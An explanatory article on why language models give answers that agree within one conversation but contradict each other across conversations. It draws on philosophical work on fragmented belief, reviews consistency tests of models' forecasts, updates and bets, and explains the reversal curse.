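# Locally consistent but globally incoherent beliefs in language models

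## What local and global coherence mean

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. If you ask a model several related questions in one conversation, its answers mostly fit together, but they sometimes conflict if you ask the same questions in separate conversations. Each answer may be reasonable alone, or beside any one of the others, even though they cannot all be true. Computer scientists now measure this pattern in models. Philosophers described a very similar pattern in people decades earlier, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

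### Weights and context

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To train it, developers feed it passages from an enormous body of text and slightly adjust its weights, the numbers inside the model, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They repeat this over the whole body of text.

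Training a model to predict the next token does not involve checking one passage against another. If one web page dates a battle to 1641 and another to 1642, training reduces the error on each page in turn, and the finished model gives some probability to both dates. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that because text from the internet is incoherent, a model that learns it well should be expected to be incoherent too. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of texts or on people's ratings of its answers. Those ratings can reward qualities that next-token prediction does not, such as truthfulness.

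A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Any other information that affects an answer must come from the context, which is the text given to the model, including the question, any pasted documents and the model's own earlier replies. If a user tells a model that Ann has moved to Leeds, the model can use that fact as long as the sentence remains in the context. The next conversation starts from the same weights, without that sentence. (Some products save notes and paste them into later conversations, but these notes are also context.) Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, noted the same limit in attempts to make models more consistent by adding relevant facts to the input. Adding facts this way doesn't change the weights, so the model's answers to every other question stay the same.

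Within one conversation, a model can read its previous answer and stay consistent with it. Separate conversations share only the model's weights, so any agreement between them has to come from what the model learned in training.

### Belief and its two kinds of coherence

For these measurements, a model's belief is whatever it treats as true, or as probable to some degree, in its answers and choices. This definition makes no claim about experience. It includes choices because they can conflict with the model's answers. For example, a model that puts the chance of rain at 2 percent and then cancels a picnic because of rain has given conflicting evidence about a single belief.

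For degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues offer a recipe that uses only next-token probabilities. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probability it gives to every way of saying yes; call the total as(p). Do the same for every way of saying no, and call that ds(p). The degree of belief is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If 0.6 of the probability goes to affirmations, 0.2 to denials and the rest to evasions, the model believes p to degree 0.75. The degree of belief in "not p" comes from a separate question, and the formula doesn't require the two to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave this open, because a definition that guaranteed coherence could never show a model to be incoherent. They also restrict the definition to revealed belief. It would fail for a model that can lie by giving answers that contradict its beliefs.

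Local coherence is agreement among statements made in one context or on one narrow topic. Global coherence is agreement among all of a model's answers across separate contexts, so that one possible world, or one probability distribution, fits them all. A small example shows how a set of answers can have the first without the second. Suppose that in three separate conversations a model asserts:

- exactly one of Ann and Bob is home;
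- exactly one of Bob and Cy is home;
- exactly one of Ann and Cy is home.

Any two of these can be true together. If Ann and Cy are home and Bob is out, the first two hold. All three cannot be true, because there are only two states to be in, home and out, and three people; two of them must match. Counting the cases gives a little more:

| Who differs from the others | Ann and Bob differ | Bob and Cy differ | Ann and Cy differ |
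|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | no | no | no |
| Ann | yes | no | yes |
| Bob | yes | yes | no |
| Cy | no | yes | yes |

The number of pairs that differ is always zero or two. If a model gives probabilities that come from a single joint distribution over Ann, Bob and Cy, the three probabilities that a pair differs add up to the expected number of differing pairs. That sum can't exceed 2, so their average can't exceed 2/3. A model that answers 0.9 for each pair has a total of 2.7, which no joint distribution can produce. Someone who trusted the model and paid 90 cents for each of three tickets, each worth a dollar if its pair differs, would spend $2.70 and collect at most $2.

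Each 0.9 is possible by itself. For Ann and Bob, there could be a 45 percent chance that only Ann is home, a 45 percent chance that only Bob is, and a 5 percent chance each for both and neither. The other pairs can have the same numbers. Each person then has an even chance of being home in every distribution, so the distributions agree about the people they share. But no single distribution over all three people fits every pair, because if the probability that exactly one person is home is 0.9 for the first two pairs, it can be at most 0.2 for the third.

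*Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) retells a story with this structure that the mathematician Ernst Specker published in 1960. A seer shows his daughter's suitors three closed boxes and asks which of them hold a gem. Any prediction must mark at least two boxes alike, both full or both empty. The seer has the suitor open such a pair, and exactly one of the two always turns out to hold a gem. This could not keep happening if opening a box only revealed what was already inside. What the suitor finds in one box must depend on which other box he opens with it. Ordinary boxes don't behave this way, but a language model easily can, because it computes each answer afresh from the context. Its answer about Ann may depend on who else the question mentions.

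Liang and colleagues also extend the boxes to a ring of any odd number, in which one can open only neighbours together. The equivalent with people is a circle of 101, with the claim that exactly one of each neighbouring pair is home. Any 100 of the 101 claims can be true together, but not all 101, so a spot check that omits even one claim cannot detect the inconsistency. The limit on the average probability also rises from 2/3 to 100/101, so a model that hedged slightly, giving each claim a probability of 0.9, would be coherent.

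### Fragmented belief

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis described an inconsistency of this kind in his own beliefs. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. Again, any two of these beliefs are compatible, but all three are not. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which were active in different situations and never all at once. One fragment included the direction of the street, another included the direction of the railway, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. Neither fragment included the conjunction of all three, so he never believed it. When he put the fragments together, his beliefs changed immediately, and he concluded that the street and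 the railway both ran northeast–southwest.

Lewis reasoned that if believing something means having it in at least one fragment, then reasoning from one belief is safe, but reasoning from two may mix fragments and reach a conclusion that no fragment contains. The same consequence applies to language models.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes the behaviour that would justify Lewis's description. When the man is asked on Nassau Street which way is north, he points across the street. When he is asked on the train, he points along the track. In either place he will say that the street and the railway are parallel. A theory that gives him a single map must treat some of this behaviour as not guided by belief. Egan finds this implausible because all of it looks equally deliberate. Robert Stalnaker made a similar argument in 1984, that each of a person's actions can follow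 some coherent picture of the world even though no one picture guides them all.

The most exact version comes from *Fragmentation and information access*, by the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo (2019). In one example, a man called Jack can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but cannot name the person in 23-H when asked. A list of the facts Jack possesses is not enough to predict what he can answer. That takes a table showing what information he can access for each kind of task. Such a table can also represent contradictory beliefs. For example, a witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups and just as confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. It would be a mistake to call this witness unsure about the beard, since an unsure witness would hesitate. Averaging a model's answers over many contexts and reporting the result as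 its opinion risks the same mistake.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, argue that requiring a single set of probabilities across all rows is too demanding. Suppose each sentence in a chain obviously follows from the one before. A sensible person should never be less confident in the conclusion of an obvious step than in its premise, so they must be at least as confident in the last sentence as in the first. But the last sentence may be a theorem that nobody has noticed. Respecting every obvious step in one set of probabilities therefore means respecting all the unobvious consequences as well. Elga and Rayo instead give each row its own probabilities and require these to obey the usual rules for the sentences the person is attending to at that moment. They call this local coherence too, and it is close to the sense defined above.

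Their sketch of how thinking works, in which a logical insight gained in one condition passes into every row of the table, fits language models badly. When a model detects a contradiction halfway through a conversation, its context changes but its weights do not, so the same contradiction can reappear in the next conversation.

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that belief fragments correspond to nothing psychologically real. Saying that a belief guides behaviour when its fragment is active explains little if "active" just means "guiding behaviour". If we discovered the actual conditions under which people retrieve a memory, those conditions would explain the behaviour, and we would no longer need the fragments. Elga and Rayo stay neutral about mechanism, which doesn't answer the objection. They claim only that a table with reasonably broad rows describes behaviour systematically.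 For language models, Norby's demand for an explanation seems right. Calling a model's beliefs fragmented only restates that its answers contradict each other, and explaining them requires identifying which features of training or of the question produce which answer.

People contradict themselves on mundane matters of fact. In 2025 Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, gave 500 people sets of three questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. When the questions came in that order, 20.5 percent gave inconsistent answers. In the reverse order, which brings the relevant knowledge to mind first, 8 percent did. Most of those who then revised an answer moved towards consistency. Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that fragments are needed to explain this, because all three questions concern one topic. They suspect that inconsistency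 is normal in a large stock of beliefs, since checking every belief against every other would take too much computation, and that people fix only the inconsistencies among beliefs they have in mind at the same time.

### Whether a model has beliefs at all

Hase and colleagues defend the word "belief" as useful. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that even if we call a raccoon's belief a "registration" or a "data-structure", we will still predict the animal's behaviour by the ordinary logic of belief. They add that strict definitions tend to exclude many beliefs that people sincerely hold, and that the characteristics of belief, including logical consistency, come in degrees.

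The models Hase and colleagues tested, which had about 100 million weights each and were tiny by present standards, showed these marks of belief only weakly. On one set of questions, the models gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 69.5 percent of the time. When a model correctly accepted a fact such as "a viper is a vertebrate", it was right about a consequence such as "a viper has a brain" 85.6 percent of the time. But when it rejected the consequence, it also rejected the fact, as logic requires, only 16.5 percent of the time. Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had beliefs to a limited extent, though one could as easily conclude that "belief" is the wrong word for what they had.

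Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a model that contradicts itself violates any standard of rationality at all. No such standard applies to a toaster, for example. They argue that belief is a state that is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model trained purely on next-token prediction have a different function, which is to match the text, so a false state that helps with this is not defective. Such a model has no beliefs in their sense and is not required to be coherent, even if it contains an accurate picture of the world. Fine-tuning for truthfulness can change this by giving the states a new function. They acknowledge, however, that human raters reward what the raters believe is true, which may not be close enough to the truth.

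If the aim is truth, coherence follows from a theorem of the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose we score a set of probabilities by adding up the squared distance of each from the facts (1 for true, 0 for false), so that lower is better. For any incoherent set, there is a coherent one that scores better whatever the facts are. The three 0.9s score 0.83 if one of Ann, Bob and Cy differs from the other two, and 2.43 if all three match. Replacing each 0.9 with 2/3 lowers these scores to 0.67 and 1.33, so we can tell that 2/3 is the better answer without finding out who is home.

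The argument is about what a truth-seeking model ought to do. It is less useful for diagnosing real models, which developers train first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness. When such a model contradicts itself, it may be failing to be truthful, or it may be accurately reproducing the contradictions in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues see no way to tell which without controlling how coherent that text was.

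The computer scientist Jacob Andreas has argued that a language model's beliefs belong to the authors it simulates. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether one inferred degree of belief predicts a model's various answers, but leaves open whether that belief belongs to the underlying model, to one running conversation or to a persona. If every conversation is a separate believer, two conversations that contradict each other are a disagreement between believers rather than incoherence. But the person who asked both questions still has two answers from the same weights that cannot both be true. Because global coherence is defined over answers, researchers can test for it without first deciding how many believers there are.

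## Testing whether a model's answers agree with each other

A consistency test compares a model's answers with each other instead of with an answer key. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) describe the general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester chooses questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, asks the model each one separately, and checks whether its answers are related in that way too. Suppose that in 2023 a model gave Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. To be consistent, it also had to give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win the Cup without doing so. If it said 40 percent, at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Passing the test proves little about whether the answers are correct, because two wrong answers can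 also be consistent.

Consistency tests differ mainly in how wide a range of behavior they cover. The narrowest compare a model's answers to two wordings of the same question, and the widest compare its statements with its actions.

### Rewording and negation

A model should give the same answer to two wordings of one question. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, a set of 328 phrasings covering 38 kinds of fact, and found that the models of the time often changed their answers when the phrasing changed. That year Nora Kassner and colleagues also built BeliefBank, which stored a model's yes-or-no answers outside the model and used a separate program to flip the ones that clashed most with the rest.

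Wording can change a model's answer even to very simple questions. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked seven models whether a given item was in a list of three or four items, more than 60 million times in all. The models were right 98.6 percent of the time on average. But Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, correctly answered that East is not in the set "Hearts, Clubs, Spades" and answered incorrectly when the list read "Hearts, Spades, Clubs". Reordering the list changed the answer to a few percent of the questions.

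That is well above the overall error rate, partly because a list of four has 24 possible orders, which gives each question about it 24 chances to get a wrong answer. If errors fell at random, an error rate of 1.4 percent would produce a disagreement on about 29 percent of such questions. The observed rate is only a few percent, so the errors must cluster on particular lists and phrasings.

Rewording tests also work when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human and scores positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). If there are no pawns on the board and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. On 200,000 such positions, Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent.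 In one of the worst examples, the estimated chance of winning changed by 69 points. At least one of those two estimates must be badly wrong, even if nobody knows the correct one.

For language models they used forecasts, since no one can know yet what will be true in 2035. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models in 2023, 380 questions in 1,220 versions. One question, worded in two ways, was whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will fall below half by 2035. In a negated pair, one question was whether more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and the other was whether half or fewer will be. The table gives the share of strong violations, those scoring above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

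| Test | What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Every wording gets the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Negation | The two probabilities add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Change over time | For example, a world record never gets worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |

GPT-4 did much better on all three, but not on a test of Bayes' rule, which relates conditional probabilities. It still failed that test 58.8 percent of the time.

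Doing well on one consistency test doesn't mean a model will do well on the others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question first and answer the two together. This put both questions in one context, where models are usually consistent anyway, and strong negation failures fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent. Rewording failures rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent, a difference of only five questions out of 104. That is too few to show that the instruction did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) describes a similar result from Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023), who found that ChatGPT was more consistent than other models under negation but still likely to change its answer when they paraphrased the question.

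Test results depend heavily on what is reworded. Fluri and colleagues also tested a model trained to predict whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact seldom changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. A model with a low failure rate on random questions can therefore still have many inconsistencies that a deliberate search would find.

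### From one answer to another

Entailment tests use questions with different answers, like the two World Cup forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures the size of a contradiction by betting against it. It treats each forecast as the price of a dollar ticket, like those for Ann, Bob and Cy. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it both tickets for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most a dollar.

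The trader can exploit the World Cup forecasts in the same way, though less obviously. The trader buys a "survives the group" ticket from the model for 40 cents and sells the model a "wins the Cup" ticket for 50 cents, making 10 cents before the tournament starts.

| What happens to Argentina | Trader receives | Trader pays | Profit, with the 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes out in the group stage | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |
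| Survives the group, doesn't win | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| Wins the Cup | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |

The trader makes at least 10 cents whatever happens, without knowing anything about football. This guaranteed profit measures very different contradictions in the same unit, and it can be calculated immediately. Checking the forecasts against outcomes means either waiting for the event or testing the model on past events. Paleka and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information from after the event can leak into tests on past events.

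Decisions can contradict each other, as forecasts can. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo decide on bail for 1,560 suspects and then altered the criminal records. In 78 cases, or 5 percent, the model refused bail to a suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. They suspect the rate is this low because each suspect was described by only a few details, so a simple rule covers most cases.

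The same stored fact can also be relevant to quite different tasks. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) studied gpt-4o's mistakes. According to Hergert and colleagues, the facts tested were city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Mistakes are more informative here than right answers. Two prompts may each produce the right population because that figure is common in the training text, but if both produce the same wrong figure, the model is probably using the same stored belief for both.

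Wolfram and Schein found that gpt-4o repeated its mistakes when they rephrased a prompt or changed its language. But its answers to substantially different prompts that relied on the same information were often inconsistent with each other. As a hypothetical example, a model might give the same inflated population for a city in English and in French, but then place that city too low in a list sorted by population. Wolfram and Schein concluded that gpt-4o's answers may not reflect a single model of the world. gpt-4o would therefore look consistent in a test that only reworded or translated prompts.

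In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how much a model knows about topics close to a given fact. They started with 995 questions that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. For example, it correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. When they added misleading context, such as several other speakers agreeing that the answer was another mathematician, Jacob Palis, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 33.8 percent.

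To predict which facts would hold up, they collected about eight neighbouring questions for each of 2,000 facts, for instance about the same person's career. A fact's score is

S = r × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₘ)^(1/m),

where r is the share of attempts in which the model gets the fact itself right and r₁ to rₘ are the shares for its m neighbours. A single neighbour that the model never gets right brings the score down to zero. Across four models, and again using only facts that the model got right every time, Xu and colleagues compared the top 35 percent by this score with the bottom 35 percent. When other speakers contradicted the model, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 points in the top group and by 23 to 29 points in the bottom group.

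So knowing the neighbouring facts helps, though even the best-supported facts lost more than ten points. The score counts correct answers, so it isn't strictly a consistency test. A model with a detailed, coherent but false picture of Viana's career would score very badly. Famous facts probably have famous neighbours too, so part of the score may reflect how often the topic appeared in training.

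### Whole sets of answers

The example of Ann, Bob and Cy showed that checking answers in pairs is not enough. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) therefore score whole sets of answers in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. They wrote 390 case files, each with a list of premises about something like a meeting schedule, access rights or a diagnosis, and five to eight linked questions. In the basic condition, a model gets the premises and one question at a time, and must label a statement as entailed by the premises, contradicted by them, or unknown.

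A program called a solver then checks whether the premises and all the model's answers are consistent, meaning they can all be true at once. An answer of "entailed" adds the statement to the list the solver checks, "contradicted" adds the statement's negation, and "unknown" adds nothing. Salla and colleagues also count how many answers would have to change to make a set consistent, and how often a new answer makes a previously consistent set inconsistent.

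When answering directly, five models got 74 to 80 percent of the individual questions right, but only 46 to 56 percent of their sets of answers were consistent. Restoring consistency would have required changing about two answers on average.

Some of these failures come from a single wrong answer rather than a contradiction between answers, because the check includes the premises. If the premises entail a statement and the model calls it contradicted, that answer alone makes the whole set fail. If the premises leave the statement open and the model calls it entailed, the set fails only if another answer conflicts with it. A wrong "unknown" never causes a failure, so a model that answered "unknown" to everything would always pass. The pass rate therefore reflects both disagreement between answers and misreading of the premises.

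Salla and colleagues then used the solver to help models revise their answers. When a new answer makes the set inconsistent, the solver picks out a group of answers that can't all be true, and the model receives that group and proposes a revision. The procedure prefers revisions that withdraw as few earlier answers as possible. This raised DeepSeek-R1's pass rate from 0.56 to 0.94, and all five models ended between 0.88 and 0.94. Accuracy on single questions rose by about five points.

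The solver enforces the same property that the pass rate measures, so the rise in that rate is less impressive than it looks. The rise does show that a program can catch many of a model's contradictions before a user sees them. The method doesn't change the model's weights, and it requires translating each answer into formal logic, which the models did correctly about 93 percent of the time.

Salla and colleagues report that models answered "unknown" about as often after the intervention as before, 17 to 19 percent of the time, so the gain in consistency didn't come from evading more questions. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of their method, which replaces an inconsistent answer with "unknown". Making 30 percent of sets consistent this way, at about five questions per set, should have raised the share of "unknown" answers by about six percentage points.

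### Changing beliefs and acting on them

A coherent believer also changes its mind by the right amount when evidence arrives. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested this with medical records. They showed seven models part of a record, such as the number of pregnancies and the blood glucose level, and read off from the next-token probabilities how likely each model thought it that the patient had diabetes. Call this p₁. They then revealed the rest of the record and asked again, which gave p₂. They also asked how probable the new measurements would be if the patient had diabetes (a) and if not (b). Together with p₁, these two answers settle what p₂ should have been:

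p₂* = a·p₁ / (a·p₁ + b·(1 − p₁)).

If p₁ is 0.3 and the new measurements are twice as probable for a diabetic, p₂* comes to 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46.

The mean squared gap between p₂ and p₂* was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent of the seven models, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. A model with a gap of 50 percentage points every time would score 0.25. Pal and colleagues report a largest average gap of 30 points, which is compatible with a score of 0.25 because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

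For every model except GPT-4o, p₂* predicted the actual diagnosis better than p₂ did, even though models have little practice at estimating how probable a blood pressure reading is given diabetes. p₁ also did better than p₂ for six of the seven models, so those models made better predictions before they saw the rest of the record. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, from Apple, reports more mixed results. Some ways of having a model update came close to Bayes' rule, but others that departed from it often did better on the task. Exact updating gives poor results when the probabilities that go into it are poor, as the models' evidently were in those cases.

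A model's actions can also be checked against its stated probabilities, as when it cancels a picnic over a 2 percent chance of rain. Pal and colleagues asked models for their probabilities on open questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. They then told the models the market's probability, gave them some money and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that puts an event at 60 percent when the market puts it at 40 percent should bet on the event. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, it should stake (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or a third of what it has.

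In every setting, models bet on the side favoured by their own stated beliefs no more than 79 percent of the time, and OpenAI's models bet on the other side in most cases. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the right ones than if they had never bet.

Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, and choosing a side takes no calculation of stakes, so trouble with arithmetic doesn't explain why they bet against their stated beliefs. The market price is new information, and a sensible forecaster might move some way towards it, but that should only make the bet smaller. To end up on the opposite side, a model would have to move past the market price. A model's choices of side under two different goals correlated at around 85 to 90 percent, so the models were betting fairly consistently on some basis other than their stated beliefs.

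Standing by an answer when challenged is a milder kind of action. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* sets the standard that a model should not give way more often on answers it is more confident in. A model can meet this standard whether it gives way often or rarely overall. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were incorrect and scored how well they met the standard on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.84, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44.

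On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when Pal and colleagues took its confidence from next-token probabilities and 0.64 when they took it from repeated answers. By the first measure, the model gave way most on its firmest beliefs, while by the second it behaved quite sensibly. A mismatch between belief and action can therefore come from how researchers measured the belief, so it is more convincing when it appears under several measures. In the betting experiment, the mismatch appeared both with probabilities that the models stated in words and with next-token probabilities.

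### Consistency without commitment

A forecaster that answers "50 percent" to everything passes the rewording and negation tests perfectly. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, show how far this problem can distort a comparison of models. They took 204 problems from FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in ordinary English. For each conclusion they asked a model whether the premises entail it and, separately, whether the premises entail its negation. Let p and q be the probabilities that the model answers yes to these two questions. Consistent premises can't entail both, so Mohammad and Hasan define the violation as

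v = max(0, p + q − 1).

Ranking models by contradictions alone can favor a model that rarely takes a position. Among four small models, Qwen2.5-3B had by far the lowest average violation, 0.025, but it took a position on only 7.4 percent of the problems. It said no to almost everything, with p + q averaging 0.115. TinyLlama-1.1B took a position on 79.4 percent, with p + q averaging 1.7, and contradicted itself on every problem.

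Saying no to both questions is sometimes correct, since the premises neither prove nor disprove 62 of the 204 conclusions. But Qwen2.5-3B said no to both more than 90% of the time, whether or not the premises settled the conclusion. A perfect reasoner would have p + q equal to 1 on the 142 problems the premises settle and 0 on the other 62, for an average of about 0.70 and no violations.

Logic doesn't impose the general trade-off between coherence and commitment that Mohammad and Hasan describe, as the perfect reasoner shows. Part of the pattern follows directly from the formula, in which v can be positive only if p + q exceeds 1. They also found it only in models with 1 to 8 billion weights, so larger models may well not show it. Still, they seem right to advise reporting how often a model commits itself alongside how often it contradicts itself.

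The exact form of the question also affects which failures a test catches. If a test asks for the probability of an event and of its opposite, as Fluri and colleagues did, the two must add up to 1, so low answers to both count as a failure. A forecaster that always says 50 percent passes this test but fails one that asks about three outcomes of which only one can happen, because its answers add up to 150 percent.

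### Random variation

Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers at Wharton found that GPT-4o's results dropped sharply when they required it to get a question right on every repeat. If a model says yes to a question 80 percent of the time, its answers will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of the time when it is asked the identical question twice. If a rewording test on this model also finds 32 percent disagreement, that is no evidence that the wording affected the answers. The disagreement may not even be a contradiction, because a model that believes something to degree 0.8 might reasonably say yes 80 percent of the time.

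Repeating an identical question shows how much a model's answers disagree by chance. Fluri and colleagues asked the same forecasting questions four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20 percent of the strong violations in their rewording test. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) reports 500 trials of GPT-4 in each condition, on tasks such as counting and sorting. Trivial changes of wording could shift accuracy far more than chance would.

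If random slips caused most of the failures, taking the majority of 20 answers to each question should remove most of them. On the case files of Salla and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had a pass rate of 0.60 when it gave a single answer with written reasoning, and majority voting raised it only to 0.63. Voting is done separately for each question, so the majority answers can still contradict each other.

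Steady answers don't guarantee coherence either. Qwen3-30B showed no variation on the 995 questions that Xu and colleagues selected, but it got about two thirds of them wrong once the context was misleading.

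## Facts that can be recalled in only one direction

In Elga and Rayo's example, Jack can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H but cannot say who lives in 23-H. Language models fail in the same way, often more completely. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when asked about B, which researchers call the reversal curse. This is a failure of global coherence because "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" and "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" are true in exactly the same possible worlds, so any single probability distribution must give them the same probability. Unlike most of the inconsistencies described so far, the reversal curse has a fairly well understood cause in training.

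### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse* and tested it with facts about fictitious people. They had GPT-4 write names and descriptions, which they paired at random. In 30 facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another 30 the description always came first. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such facts can be reversed. There were 30 paraphrases for each order in which a fact appeared, making 3,600 short documents in total. The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on these documents.

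When the question followed the order of the training text, the largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time. It gave the right description 50 percent of the time, partly because a description is harder to match word for word. When the question reversed the order, the two scores were 0.1 and 0.0 percent.

Even when a model can't produce the answer to a reversed question, a weak memory of the fact might make the right name slightly more probable. Berglund and colleagues tested for this by comparing the probability of the right name with that of a random name. They found no significant difference in 12 training runs across four model sizes, and the right name was slightly less probable in 11 of the 12. Enlarging the training set to 40,000 documents did not help either.

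They also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It succeeded 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it ten times to name a child of each parent, and it named the celebrity at least once for only 33 percent of the pairs. Fine-tuning may have made GPT-4 less likely to answer questions about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without any fine-tuning showed a similar gap.

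This second experiment is weaker evidence than the first because Berglund and colleagues could not see GPT-4's training text. The parents are also obscure, so GPT-4 may have learned little about them. Roger Grosse and colleagues provided better evidence about ordinary training in 2023, when they estimated how much individual training passages affected the answers of models with up to 52 billion weights. When a question mentioned A and the answer was B, passages with A before B affected the answer far more than passages with B before A.

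Not every sentence of the form "A is B" can be validly reversed. For example, "all whales are mammals" does not imply that all mammals are whales. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the task by a relation and its proper inverse, such as "parent of" and "child of". Even then, the inverse may have several right answers, since a parent can have several children. Berglund and colleagues asked the model about each parent ten times because it might name a sibling of the celebrity. Their invented descriptions avoid this problem because each fits exactly one person.

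### The same fact in the context

A model that cannot reverse a fact it learned in training can usually reverse the same fact when it appears in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models three worked examples, followed by a statement about an invented celebrity, and asked for the statement in reverse. Three of the four model sizes scored 100 percent in both directions, and the smallest scored 96.7 percent in one direction and 100 percent in the other.

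In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more systematically, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on the invented celebrities or pasted the entire training set into its context, then had it choose among four names for each description. The model was right nearly every time with the documents in context and almost never after fine-tuning, although guessing would have scored 25 percent. It did worse than chance because it always preferred names that had followed a description somewhere in training, and the right names never had. A score near zero on this test therefore reflects a bias towards certain names as well as a failure to link the description to the right name.

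The contrast makes sense because a model with the sentence in its context can find the description and copy the name beside it, without needing a stored link from the description to the name.

The failure was less complete when the facts supported each other. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories based on real animals and objects, and replaced the words with nonsense so that the model could not already know the facts. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on this data. They suggest that the model could use other facts to infer the reversal. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which makes "eagles are a type of bird" more probable. Real facts usually have related facts like these, so experiments on isolated invented facts probably overstate how often models fail on familiar subjects.

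### Why training stores a one-way link

A very small memory shows how a link can work in one direction only. Represent each item by a vector, a list of numbers, scaled to have length 1. The memory is a matrix, a square table of numbers, that starts with zeros everywhere. Training on "a, then b" adds the matrix b·aᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in b times the j-th number in a. To ask what goes with a, multiply the matrix by a:

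(b·aᵀ)a = b(a·a) = b,

since a·a = 1 for a vector of length 1. Asking with b gives

(b·aᵀ)b = b(a·b).

The number a·b measures how much the two vectors overlap. If they are orthogonal (at right angles), a·b is zero and the memory returns nothing. If they overlap slightly, with a·b equal to 0.1 for example, the memory returns 0.1b, which is a faint copy of the question rather than a.

Training on the same fact a thousand times makes the forward answer a thousand times stronger but leaves the reverse answer at zero. This is consistent with the experiment on invented celebrities, where extra documents did not help the model answer the reverse question. The memory can answer that question only if it also contains the matrix a·bᵀ, which next-token training adds only when b comes before a in the text.

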